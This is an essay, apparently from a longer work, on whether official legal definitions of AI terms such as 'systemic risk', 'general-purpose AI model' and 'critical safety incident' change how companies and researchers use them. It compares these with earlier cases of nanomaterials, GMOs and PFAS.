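Legal authority alone is enough to give a definition legal effect. Before 2 August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act's definitions, although the Commission could not yet penalise them. But without penalties, companies probably won't make much use of a definition in their compliance work. They may still comply out of respect for the law or because penalties are coming, but they have little reason to spend money on getting doubtful cases right.

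Making definitions public and open to revision does little without authority. NIST's glossary of trustworthy AI is both, but companies can ignore it. North Carolina's technology department borrowed from it anyway, presumably because writing its own definitions would have been a lot of work. This is closer to what the philosophers want than compliance under threat of a fine, because the department chose the definitions for their usefulness.

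A final interpreter matters when people accept the same wording but read it differently. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, no court ruled on what OpenAI's framework required, so OpenAI and the Midas Project each kept their own reading. A court could have settled the question legally, even if the losing side still disagreed. Nobody has that authority over ordinary language, which is one reason the meanings of stipulated terms tend to drift there.

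The power to revise definitions helps legislators correct mistakes, as they tried to do with "safety component" in 2026, but it also hinders uptake among researchers. A researcher who treats 10^25 FLOP as the mark of a dangerous model may have to relearn the concept after the Commission's review, and her older papers will use it in an outdated sense. Doctors face the same problem whenever the WHO revises its classification, but they have a strong reason to put up with it because much depends on doctors understanding terms in the same way.

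The practical need for a common meaning may matter more to whether a definition is adopted than any power a legislature has. Laboratories that want to compare test results need to agree on what counts as loss of control, but they need to agree on what counts as a critical safety incident in California only if they want to compare their legal risks.

### Does the law change only a label?

The phrase "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU AI Act seems to be only a label for a legal category. If the Act said "Article 51 model" instead, every provider would owe the same duties and the Commission would have the same powers. This suggests that legislators have not changed the concept of systemic risk.

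The objection is right about the concept outside the law, but legislators did create a new legal concept. *Definitions in law across legal cultures and jurisdictions* describes legal definitions as directives for interpreting a text, which can create new legal concepts as well as clarify existing ones. No earlier concept covered exactly the risks that Article 3(65) does, and officials now use its definition to decide what companies must do. Deutsch likewise grants that the label is the trivial part of a good technical term, and that finding a property worth labelling takes some insight.

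*The Non-Conservativeness of Legal Definitions* goes further, arguing that a definition that makes an ordinary concept more precise changes the expression's meaning rather than merely adding to it. If so, the law changes more than Deutsch's account of a harmless extra sense suggests. But the article concludes that drafters should avoid such definitions if they want legal language to stay consistent with natural language. A definition that changes legal language but not ordinary speech widens the gap between them, so it doesn't solve the implementation problem.

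The choice of label can still have effects. Cappelen points out that people often recognise a continuing debate by its words, so a new word for an improved concept of terrorism would fail to connect with the existing debate. He also suggests, very tentatively, that words may help to sustain social categories. If so, changing the meaning of "family" might change what families are, while introducing a new word such as "scramies" might not. By choosing "systemic risk", legislators connected their category to existing worries about large-scale failure, which "Article 51 model" would not have done. They also made it easy for readers to read the term in its financial sense.

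### Forced use and deliberate avoidance

A company may use a definition to avoid a fine without adopting it. The engineers at Larkfield fill in their template with set wording they don't really understand, and the lawyers check the result.

Forced use can nevertheless become genuine use. Queloz and Bieber point out that children learn the basic concepts of arithmetic under some compulsion and only later become able to criticise them. They quote Bernard Williams, who observed that pupils often start listening because they have to, and that a good teacher gives them other reasons. On Bicchieri's theory, fear of sanctions is also one of the ordinary motives for following a social norm, so social expectations could in time sustain a usage that began with penalties.

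The analogy with school holds only if those better reasons emerge. A pupil who learns to multiply finds it useful whenever she shops. A Larkfield engineer who has filled in twenty assessments may come to find the Act's category useful too, perhaps because it separates dangers that come from advanced capabilities from those that any popular product would pose. But she may just as easily learn which phrases the lawyers will accept, and her forms would look the same in both cases.

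A company can also understand a definition and deliberately stay outside it. Suppose Larkfield plans a model with 200 billion parameters. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the EU's threshold. Training it on 8 trillion would take only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption would no longer apply, and the model might well be nearly as capable with a fifth less data.

A company that deliberately stays just outside a legal definition must understand it well, so in one sense the concept has been successfully implemented, even though it fails to serve the purpose for which legislators introduced it. The philosophers' debate tends to treat adopting a concept and serving its purpose as the same thing, because a speaker who adopts a better concept of disability usually shares the aims behind it. But a regulated company can master a legal definition without sharing the legislature's aims.

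Legislators can limit this kind of avoidance by not relying on a numerical threshold alone. In the EU, the Commission could still designate Larkfield's trimmed model, whereas California has no equivalent power. The drawback of such a power is that companies can no longer be sure which models the law will cover.

A company might avoid having a "critical safety incident" to report by not looking for one. The reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and the deception clause concerns behaviour that a developer finds only by checking its own monitoring closely. SB 53's publication duties and the threat of other lawsuits encourage companies to check, but the definition itself creates a slight incentive to check less.

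### One term, several legislators

Some of these terms have several official meanings. For example, the EU's Code of Practice and California's reporting clause treat "loss of control" differently. These differences don't undermine legal effect, because each text applies only to its own duties.

A term can have several meanings without confusing people much. According to Matsui, speakers can belong to several groups and switch between their dialects. A lawyer with clients in Brussels and Sacramento does this as part of the job. A company can also keep a separate form for each jurisdiction.

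Researchers are much less likely to adopt a legal definition when there are several official ones. A researcher who would use "the legal definition" of loss of control has to ask which one, and will probably write her own. Nimtz's method has the same problem, since people who look to California and people who look to the EU would follow different norms. One of the few advantages that legal definitions have over philosophers' proposals is that everybody can identify the official version, and competition between legislators removes that advantage.

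Companies subject to several laws have a reason to merge their definitions. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, blends Californian and EU terms, and inside the company that blend may matter more from day to day than either original. No legislature approved it, although neither law forbids a company to use one vocabulary for two sets of duties.

### Who gains the power to define

*Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* argues that people sustain concepts by continually creating, reproducing, contesting and policing them, and that nobody designs a concept from outside this process. It may therefore be misleading to think that someone designs a concept and then has to get it into use. The paper's account fits AI vocabulary rather well, because several groups each gained a little power over what the terms mean in practice. Legislators took terms that researchers were already using,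 officials explained them in guidelines, outside experts turned them into lists of risks, and companies wrote thresholds and templates.

Queloz and Bieber's worries apply to private companies as much as to governments. Shklar distinguished the weak from the powerful, and a large company can be more powerful than the officials who supervise it. Queloz and Bieber's three checks are therefore a reasonable test for everyone who helps define AI terms.

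| Who sets the meaning | How far it reaches | How open it is | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislators, in Article 3 | The AI Act | Published in full | Voters, through elections |
| The Commission, through the 10^25 threshold | General-purpose models | Published | Parliament or Council can block a change |
| Experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Published after wide consultation | No voters; the Commission can find compliance insufficient |
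| A developer, in its SB 53 framework | That developer | Published, with reasons for major changes | The state can enforce the wording, but has little power to change it |

Every definition in the table does well on openness, and none reaches far beyond its domain. Accountability weakens further down the table. Under SB 53, large developers choose their own capability thresholds, and the people a bad threshold would endanger can't vote on it.

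There are good reasons to let experts and companies do some of this work. Few legislators could say when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, and the answer may change within a year. Queloz and Bieber accept professional control for practical reasons like these, but they suggest organising the controlling bodies democratically, so that members can vote out leaders who misuse their power. Unlike a self-governing profession, a company's safety team works for an employer that may lose money if the threshold is strict.

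The democratic worry applies on a small scale when a company writes a standard, interprets it and announces that it has met it. The company's own choices then produce the approval that was meant to constrain them. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex when it resolved an ambiguity in its own rule in its own favour. But it did not control the whole debate, because the Midas Project could read the same table and say in plain English that the safeguards were missing.

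Critics can argue that a legal definition is too narrow only while words such as "safe", "severe" and "incident" keep meanings that no company or legislature has fixed. After state officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, Californians could still call it a critical safety incident and argue that the law should cover it. If everyone had adopted the statutory meaning, that complaint would have sounded like a mistake about the law.

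## Have legal definitions changed usage in other sciences?

Chemists and biologists have had official definitions of their terms for much longer than AI researchers have, so three older cases offer some evidence on whether these definitions change how researchers use the terms. The terms are "nanomaterial", "genetically modified organism" and "PFAS", a large family of fluorinated chemicals.

Of the terms "genetically modified organism", "nanomaterial" and "PFAS", only the first had a binding definition from the start. The European Commission defined "nanomaterial" in a recommendation, which isn't binding until legislators copy it into a law, and the OECD defined "PFAS" in a report. Lawmakers also often borrow a definition from scientists, so the two groups can agree without scientists having changed their usage. Researchers using a part of the definition that officials had added would be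 better evidence that legal definitions affect scientific usage.

### Nanomaterials and the 50 per cent rule

Before 2011, scientists broadly agreed that the nanoscale runs from about 1 to 100 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. At that size a material may be stronger or more reactive than it is in bulk. There was less agreement about which materials counted as nanomaterials. ISO's definition covered materials with any external dimension at the nanoscale and materials with internal or surface structure at that scale, so it included a solid block full of nanoscale pores. The size range itself was partly a convention, since the Commission's scientific advisers found no evidence for 100 nanometres as the upper limit.

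The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* kept the range and added a counting rule. A material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, have an external dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres, so the porous block no longer qualifies. A nanomaterial may be natural, manufactured or an accidental by-product, and particles that have clumped together still count individually. The advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15 per cent, but the Commission thought this would cover too many materials.

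Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Suppose 60 per cent of the particles in a powder are spheres 50 nanometres across and the other 40 per cent are spheres 250 nanometres across. Each large sphere has 125 times the volume of a small one, so the small ones make up only about 1.2 per cent of the mass. The powder is a nanomaterial under the Commission's rule, although a chemist who weighed its parts might consider the nanoscale fraction an impurity.

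The rule clearly influenced how laboratories measure particles. In 2011, different instruments could give different results for the same powder. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) describes how specialists improved and validated methods for measuring particle size so that regulators could apply the definition. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and the NanoDefine research project wrote guidance. Legislators copied the definition into several laws, including REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. However, BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, notes that the rules on pesticides, animal feed and food packaging still do not define nanomaterials.

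Measurement also changed the definition. Equal spheres of diameter d have a surface area per unit of volume of 6/d, or 60 square metres per cubic centimetre at 100 nanometres. In 2011 the Commission let regulators treat any material above that figure as a nanomaterial, where a particular law provided for the test. In 2022 it replaced this with a test that can only rule materials out, under which anything below 6 square metres per cubic centimetre, the figure for spheres 1,000 nanometres across, is not a nanomaterial.

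The 2022 revision also limited the term to solid particles and fixed the threshold at 50 per cent, whereas the old text had let legislators set it as low as 1 per cent in special cases. Environmental and other non-governmental groups objected most to the fixed threshold, and the French health and safety agency ANSES (2023) called the new definition too restrictive. The Commission replied that "nanomaterial" should describe what most of a material's particles are, and that regulators could still act on materials below the threshold. Researchers have since updated a decision tool built for the 2011 definition to fit the new one.

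This is good evidence about laws and compliance testing but much weaker evidence about ordinary research papers, and most of it comes from the institution that wrote the definition. A paper that gives the nanoscale as 1 to 100 nanometres is not evidence of legal influence, because scientists used that range first. If materials scientists applied the 50 per cent rule in work unrelated to regulation, that would be a sign that the legal definition had changed research usage. People who study porous solids have a reason not to apply the rule, since it would exclude their subject from the field.

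### Genetically modified organisms and the 2018 ruling

Plant breeders were altering genes long before anyone regulated the practice. From the first half of the twentieth century, they used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, a method called mutagenesis, and then bred from the plants with useful mutations. Golden Promise, a barley long used to make whisky, came from seeds treated with gamma rays. In the 1970s, researchers learned to move genes between species and called the results "recombinant" or "transgenic". In everyday speech, "genetically modified" mostly came to mean organisms of this kind.

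The EU's 2001 directive defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) more broadly, as any organism other than a human being whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. An annex exempted mutagenesis from the directive's requirements. A decade later, researchers had new techniques, above all CRISPR, that could cut DNA at a chosen place and cause a mutation there. The directive's wording did not make clear whether the exemption covered these techniques.

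Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and other groups argued that newer mutagenesis methods were not exempt, and in July 2018 the Court of Justice largely agreed. It held that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only methods with a long record of safe use. The barley Golden Promise is therefore legally a GMO, but an exempt one. If a breeder used CRISPR to put the same mutation into another barley, the result would be subject to all the GMO requirements, including risk assessment, authorisation and labelling.

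Dozens of European research institutes objected to the ruling in a joint position paper, and the Commission's own chief scientific advisers recommended revising the directive. Critics argued mainly that a plant's safety depends on what is in it, however it was produced. A plant with one edited letter of DNA may be identical to one that arose by chance. Plants bred with radiation are exempt, even though radiation causes many random mutations. Other scientists and environmental groups defended the ruling, arguing that editing can also cause unintended changes and has no comparable safety record.

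Researchers still had to use the legal category in paperwork. Anyone who wanted to sow an edited wheat in a test field had to apply for permission to release a GMO. In their own writing, though, plant scientists kept calling such plants "gene-edited" or naming the technique, and it would be odd for one to call Golden Promise a GMO outside a discussion of the law.

The law eventually moved toward the objectors' position. Brunton (2026) reports in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* that the European Parliament approved Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026, with entry into force on 16 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes it as a shift in focus from how breeders made a plant to the plant's final genetic make-up. According to the European Commission, plants with changes similar to those from conventional breeding will count as conventional plants after a verification procedure.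 Edited plants with more complex changes remain under the GMO rules. Most of this applies only from July 2028, and in August 2026 the Commission was still collecting evidence for the detailed measures it must adopt first.

The Commission's 2023 proposal defined plants from new genomic techniques as a kind of genetically modified plant, then exempted those with simpler modifications from the GMO rules. It therefore kept the 2001 definition but changed the rules that apply to some of the plants it covers. European plant scientists do seem to use the administrative label "new genomic techniques" when they write about policy. That may be the clearest effect of regulation on scientists' usage in this case, and the label carries lighter legal duties.

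The ruling and the objections to it are thoroughly documented, but the effect on vocabulary is not. A position paper is written for lawmakers, so it shows what its signatories want the law to be and is only indirect evidence of how they write in journals. Someone could settle the question by counting how often papers on edited crops used "GMO" before and after July 2018, excluding papers about regulation.

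### PFAS, from one fluorinated carbon to 7 million compounds

In the early 2000s, researchers found two long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, in much of the world's environment, but they had no settled name for the wider family. *A New OECD Definition for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (Wang, Buser and colleagues, 2021) lists "perfluorinated organics" and "highly fluorinated compounds" among the early terms. In 2011 the chemist Robert Buck and colleagues published the first clear structural definition and names for more than 200 individual substances.

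Buck's definition had gaps. It required a carbon atom carrying three fluorines, which normally sits at the end of a chain, so it included a fluorinated chain with an acid group at one end but excluded the same chain with acid groups at both ends. It also covered only "highly fluorinated" substances without specifying how much fluorine that meant.

The OECD's *Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2021) closed these gaps with a simpler test. With a few exceptions, a chemical is a PFAS if it contains at least one saturated carbon atom (one with only single bonds) in a −CF₃ or −CF₂− group. The OECD stressed that the word does not indicate whether a substance is harmful. Regulators and other users who need a smaller group can choose a "working scope", as long as they explain it and do not change the general definition.

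This definition is less purely scientific than it sounds. Of the fifteen people in the writing group, most worked for regulators or other public bodies, two were at universities, and one, Buck, worked for the chemical company Chemours. But it still isn't a legal definition, because it imposes no duties.

Some regulators have used the OECD's approach. Canada starts from the OECD definition but excludes fluoropolymers, such as the coating on non-stick pans, from its current measures. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a narrower definition into a 2023 rule. A later notice, EPA (2025), repeats that definition and applies it to "any use of the term". The definition lists three structures, each with at least two fluorinated carbons, so a single fluorinated carbon is no longer enough.

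| Chemical | Fully fluorinated saturated carbons | PFAS for the OECD? | PFAS under the EPA rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | Seven, in a chain | Yes | Yes |
| Trifluoroacetic acid | One | Yes | No |
| Pesticide whose only fluorine is in one −CF₃ group | One | Yes | No |
| Tetrafluoroethylene | None, because its carbons share a double bond | No | No |

The EPA has since used the narrower meaning outside the rule. Its public web page *Pesticides Containing a Single Fluorinated Carbon* states that such compounds "are not PFAS", and later that the page has no regulatory purpose. The EPA's reason for excluding them is that molecules with one fluorinated carbon are generally less likely to persist or build up in living things. The OECD's definition doesn't depend on those properties, though they may be a sensible reason to regulate the compounds differently. A reader who knows only the OECD's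 definition would think the EPA had made a chemistry mistake.

Researchers have used the OECD's definition heavily. Schymanski, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in PubChem*, applied it to PubChem, an open database of 116 million compounds, and found more than 7 million PFAS. The lists laboratories had commonly searched held between 4,000 and 10,000. Excluding salts and mixtures left about 6.5 million PFAS in PubChem, of which only some 230,000 had a fluorinated part larger than a single carbon group. Most of these compounds therefore count as PFAS only because of the OECD's test, a distinctive feature which shows that researchers have adopted its definition.

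Not all researchers have adopted the OECD definition. *A proposed approach to defining per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* offers a different one and objects that a molecule with one fluorinated carbon can rarely be called highly fluorinated. Its strongest point is that people choose a definition for a purpose, and a laboratory looking for pollutants can't search for 7 million compounds. PubChem's team addressed that problem by letting users select smaller groups, much as the OECD had advised.

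In June 2025, twenty scientists publicly defended the OECD's definition of PFASs in *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs* (Sigmund, Venier and colleagues, 2025). They feared that a new project at the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical names, would produce a narrower definition, and that regulators could then cite IUPAC's authority to weaken their rules. The narrower definition might leave out fluorinated gases, polymers or trifluoroacetic acid. The scientists argued that governments may exempt any PFAS from regulation, but that this doesn't change whether it is a PFAS. The statement had nearly 300 signatories by mid-July, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists concerned over alternative PFAS definitions* (2025).

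In *Comment on “Scientists’ Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs”* (2025), Wallington, Metrangolo and colleagues replied for the IUPAC group. They denied any undue influence and wrote that the group had reached no conclusions, makes no regulatory recommendations and might even arrive at a broader definition. But in *Terminology and Classification of Per- and Poly-Fluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2025), IUPAC expects the project's findings to help with regulation and policy decisions, so it was reasonable to ask how a new definition would affect those decisions. However, Sigmund and colleagues offered no direct evidence of a political or commercial motive, and the project had barely begun.

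Their claim that the OECD's definition is unambiguous is also a little too strong. Two of PubChem's counts that should match differ by about 70,000 compounds, or only roughly 1 per cent, partly because the definition's wording is unclear for some ring-shaped molecules and ethers.

PFAS is the best documented of the three cases because anyone can inspect how PubChem's team turned the definition into code. The statement is weaker evidence of general usage, because people sign such statements when they feel strongly about them, and Zhanyun Wang and Ian Cousins, who co-wrote it, were defending a definition they had helped to write.

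### What helps a meaning travel

A shared way of measuring seems to have mattered most in whether scientists adopted a legal definition. Once laboratories had validated methods for counting particles, a scientist could follow the Commission's rule on nanomaterials without thinking about the law. A computer can check whether a molecule's structure meets the OECD's definition of PFAS. Sigmund and colleagues add that a narrower definition would hamper cheap tests for "total PFAS", because these would pick up substances outside it. Laboratories therefore have a practical reason to keep the broad meaning. The GMO definition, by contrast, gave researchers nothing to measure because it depended on a plant's history. A laboratory can find a mutation in an edited plant but often can't tell whether CRISPR or chance produced it.

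Funding probably helped, though the evidence is thin. In its 2011 recommendation, the Commission invited readers to use the definition in research programmes as well as in legislation, and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published guidance for the 2022 version that also mentions research purposes. A scientist whose grant pays her to test a definition will use it for the length of the grant but may drop it in her next project, so her use is closer to compliance than to uptake.

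Approval procedures are a less reliable way to change scientific usage than one might expect. They made plant scientists write "GMO" on their applications, but accepting the term for an edited wheat also meant accepting a risk assessment, a long wait and a label that many shoppers avoid. The definition with the most legal force met the most resistance, while chemists adopted the OECD's definition although nothing obliged them to. Three cases can't show that legal force causes resistance, since the definitions differed in other ways, including how many future users had helped to write them.

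Whether a definition has legal consequences may explain some of that difference. The OECD told regulators to decide separately which substances to regulate, so a chemist can call trifluoroacetic acid a PFAS without implying that anyone should ban it. The Commission's recommendation on nanomaterials has a similar recital. The 2001 directive listed exemptions, but after the Court read the list narrowly, researchers who disliked the duties had reason to dispute the label too. The 2026 regulation should test this explanation. If the duties were the main problem, European plant scientists should become more willing to call a simple edited plant genetically modified after July 2028. If they still avoid the term, they probably always thought it described the plant poorly.

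## Do AI researchers adopt the legal meanings?

Researchers coined several of the AI terms that legislators later defined, so a paper about "foundation models" or "frontier models" is weak evidence that the law influenced it. Official influence is easier to see in materials science, where researchers who count particles by the European Commission's 50 per cent rule are following officials, because officials added that rule.

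### Terms that researchers supplied

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data, usually by self-supervision, and that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June 2023 the European Parliament put the term into its version of the AI Act, for a model "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The final Act dropped the term, but California's legislators used both quoted phrases in SB 53 in 2025, so the Stanford term seems to have reached California law through the Parliament's version.

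"Frontier" has a similar history. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that researchers were already writing about frontier models when the British government organised its November 2023 AI safety summit around them. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. A month later, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which uses the same verbs to define high-impact capabilities. A researcher who writes "match or exceed" could therefore have taken the phrase from either definition.

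Sun and colleagues trace the Act's definition of an AI system to the OECD's 2019 definition, and that one to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The OECD then revised its definition with the draft Act in mind, and the final Act moved closer to the revision. A computer scientist who defines an AI system roughly as the Act does may therefore have learned the definition from the textbook rather than the Act.

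The phrase "systemic risk" came from finance, but its meaning in the Act may owe more to AI researchers. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, attributes the Act's treatment of the term partly to the AI safety debate. If so, safety researchers who share the Act's concerns about advanced models had them before the Act was written.

### How "general-purpose AI" got into the Act

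The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose. This works for software that sorts job applications but not for a chatbot, which has no single purpose. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes how policymakers suddenly faced this problem after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, and how the EU institutions then discussed ways to include general-purpose AI.

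The early drafts defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that could perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition or translation, and that people might use in a plurality of contexts. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI website, objected that this did too little to distinguish such systems from others. The objection was a good one, because a program that only transcribes speech would have counted as "general purpose". It performs one of the listed functions, and many companies could build it into their products. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a program is not general-purpose.

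Researchers proposed other definitions. In 2022 Gutierrez and colleagues described a general-purpose system as one that can accomplish "a range of distinct tasks", including some it was not specifically trained for. The final Act also refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks", but doesn't mention tasks outside the system's training. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's research arm, followed the term through the negotiations and recommended defining foundation models by their general-purpose capabilities, as established by standardised evaluations. The Act's definition depends on generality but doesn't specify any evaluations.

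In 2022, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found no common definition of general-purpose AI in the scientific literature. The next year it reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions and again found no agreement, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The definitions conflated foundation models, generative AI and general-purpose AI systems.

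Researchers therefore had no settled usage to give up, which should have made the Act's definition easier to adopt. But the lack of settled usage also makes adoption harder to detect, because with 28 definitions in circulation, some authors would have agreed with the Act by chance.

### The Berkeley profile, which adopts legal terms with changes

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, January 2025 version) is a detailed guide for developers on managing the risks of such models. It was written at the University of California, Berkeley, which the Act doesn't regulate. It is one of the clearest cases of researchers comparing their vocabulary with the law's and deciding how much of the legal vocabulary to adopt.

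Barrett and colleagues treat "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as one category and use the 2021 Stanford definition for both. They say their usage is very similar to the Act's, "except that we do not exclude AI models used for research". They want their guidance to cover research projects and models available only to a developer's own staff, because anyone with access to a dangerous model could misuse it, whether or not it is for sale.

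Both choices suit their purposes. The Act regulates a market, and its drafters wanted to protect scientific freedom. A guide to risk has no reason to ignore a model just because it hasn't been released. But this means Berkeley's researchers dropped the most recognisably legal part of the definition and kept the part that researchers had originally written.

They treat "frontier models" as the largest and most capable general-purpose models, at or near the industry's records for size, training or ability. They write that this "approximately corresponds" to the Act's general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and to "dual-use foundation models", a term from a US executive order. The match was reasonable for the models they listed in August 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gets worse over time because the Act's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP while the records rise. A model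 that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train is still presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but by late 2026 few researchers would put it at the frontier.

Legal influence is a plausible explanation, but not the only one, for a change in terminology between the profile's two versions. In 2023 Barrett and colleagues wrote mostly about "general purpose AI systems", but in the 2025 version they changed most of these references to "GPAI/foundation models". EU legislators had meanwhile made the same move from systems to models, and the researchers cite trends in "AI development and governance" as a reason for theirs. They also give the technical reason that a single large model now usually sits at the core of a general-purpose system. They write that they might switch back if developers start building powerful systems out of many smaller models.

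Barrett and colleagues also want the profile to help developers comply with the Act, and they published a separate document that matches its guidance to the Act's provisions. They were free to choose their own terms, but very different ones would have been inconvenient for the many readers who had to use the Act's.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer, although it is not a study of American law. France and Canada were the doubtful cases, but outside estimates put both the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere below the threshold. The paper therefore adopts something distinctive to California's law, probably because a number is easy to apply.

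The same researchers took their other terms from elsewhere. They described frontier AI in general in the looser research sense, as models at or near the state of the art. They drew on the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD, rather than the Act, for systemic risk. They also found that three-quarters of the binding instruments they mapped don't define general-purpose AI, so researchers in many countries have no local legal definition to adopt.

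### The International AI Safety Report, which keeps the words but not the meanings

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The EU's representative came from the Commission's AI Office, so where the experts depart from the Act, the reason can't be that nobody involved knew what was in it.

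The report defines a general-purpose AI model "for the purposes of this report" as one that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. One sentence in its explanation follows recital 99 of the EU AI Act so closely that the writers probably worked from the recital. Both give large generative models as an example because their flexible output "can readily accommodate" many different tasks.

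In the next sentence, the experts go beyond the Act and also call AI general-purpose if it can do a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology. Their examples include AlphaFold-3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally has to generate language, images or video to count, so it is doubtful that the Act covers the protein model ESM3. The experts thus used the law's wording for a category that includes different models, but a program that searched papers for legal phrases would count this as adoption.

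The report defines "systemic risks" in nearly the opposite way from the Act. The Act ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of models, while the report's glossary uses it for broader societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems" and notes that the Act defines it differently. Most of what worries the EU's regulators falls under the report's other two groups of risks, malicious use and malfunctions.

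| Risk | Group in the 2025 report | Under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Malicious use | Systemic, named in the Code of Practice |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Systemic, named in the Code |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Systemic, named in the Code |
| Disruption of the labour market | Systemic | Only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| One failure that hits everyone who relies on a model | Systemic | Only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
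| Copyright infringement | Systemic | Mainly a matter for separate copyright duties |

Larkfield's engineers, whose favourite example is a bad update that breaks a thousand products, would feel at home with the report's grouping.

The experts had a good reason not to use the Act's sense of "systemic". They sort risks by how the harm arises: someone misuses a model, a model malfunctions, or widespread use of AI changes society. If they had called every large risk from an advanced model "systemic", the third group would have included much of the other two.

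The 2026 edition still does not adopt the Act's meaning of "systemic risk", although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025. It now uses the term for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, with effects on jobs and on human autonomy as the two main examples, and a footnote again warns that the Act uses the term differently. The Act therefore had some effect on the report by prompting the footnote, but in both editions the experts considered the legal meaning and chose not to adopt it.

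Their own wording may be spreading more easily. The 2026 edition contrasts general-purpose AI with AI specialised for "one specific function or domain", and the researchers behind the twenty-jurisdiction study used the same phrase in their definition a few months later. They also cited the report for their definition of loss of control. (Taken literally, "or domain" would exclude AlphaFold-3, so even the experts' meaning isn't entirely stable.)

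Other researchers use both senses of "systemic risk" without separating them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to document safety work and assign liability for advanced AI. Its definitions section carefully sets out the Act's test, including the 10^25 threshold and the designation criteria. But its introduction refers to "systemic risks to humanity", which seems to mean very large risks and does not depend on the Union market. A careful reader can follow this, but it suggests that someone can know a legal definition well and still use the ordinary sense when not thinking about the law.

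### Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, who reject the legal sense

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes the most thorough case that the Act's definition is a mistake. The paper is part of a major conference on fairness and accountability in computing in June 2026.

In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the whole banking system. Economists came to call this kind of danger systemic risk, and a widely cited definition describes it as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 crisis, EU legislators wrote a similar idea into financial law. Most of the danger comes from the connections between banks, so a small bank can create systemic risk if enough others depend on it, while a large one can ruin its depositors without creating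 any.

From finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues derive four criteria for systemic risk. The damage is large in scale and scope. It includes collective harm, which is more than the sum of what individuals suffer. It may be impossible to reverse. And the parts of the system are connected in complex ways, so that a failure can spread unpredictably. They then distinguish four levels at which AI can create such a risk:

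- a single model that so many organisations use that its errors turn up everywhere, for instance in hiring and lending at once;
- several models that fail together because they learned from similar data, as when trading programs all sell at the same time;
- a model built into a large platform, such as xAI's Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on X;
- a model built into an institution, such as a predictive policing system that sends officers back to the places they already patrolled most.

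The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On their account, this is the wrong focus, because what depends on a model often matters more than how capable it is.

Much depends on how to read the Act's requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. It could mean that the whole category of risk exists only in advanced models, but older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so hardly anything would qualify. It could mean that the risk is significantly greater in advanced models. Or it could mean only that advanced models have the capability in question, even if ordinary ones have it too. They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the Act best.

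Suppose an amateur has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain weapon unaided and a 5 per cent chance with an older model. The risk is specific to the newest model if it raises the chance to 20 per cent, but not if the chance stays at 5 per cent, even if that is alarmingly high. Hacker and colleagues object that a model's risk can therefore stop being systemic because a competitor released a better model, even though neither the original model nor how people use it has changed. If progress stalled, it would also be hard to say which models were the most advanced.

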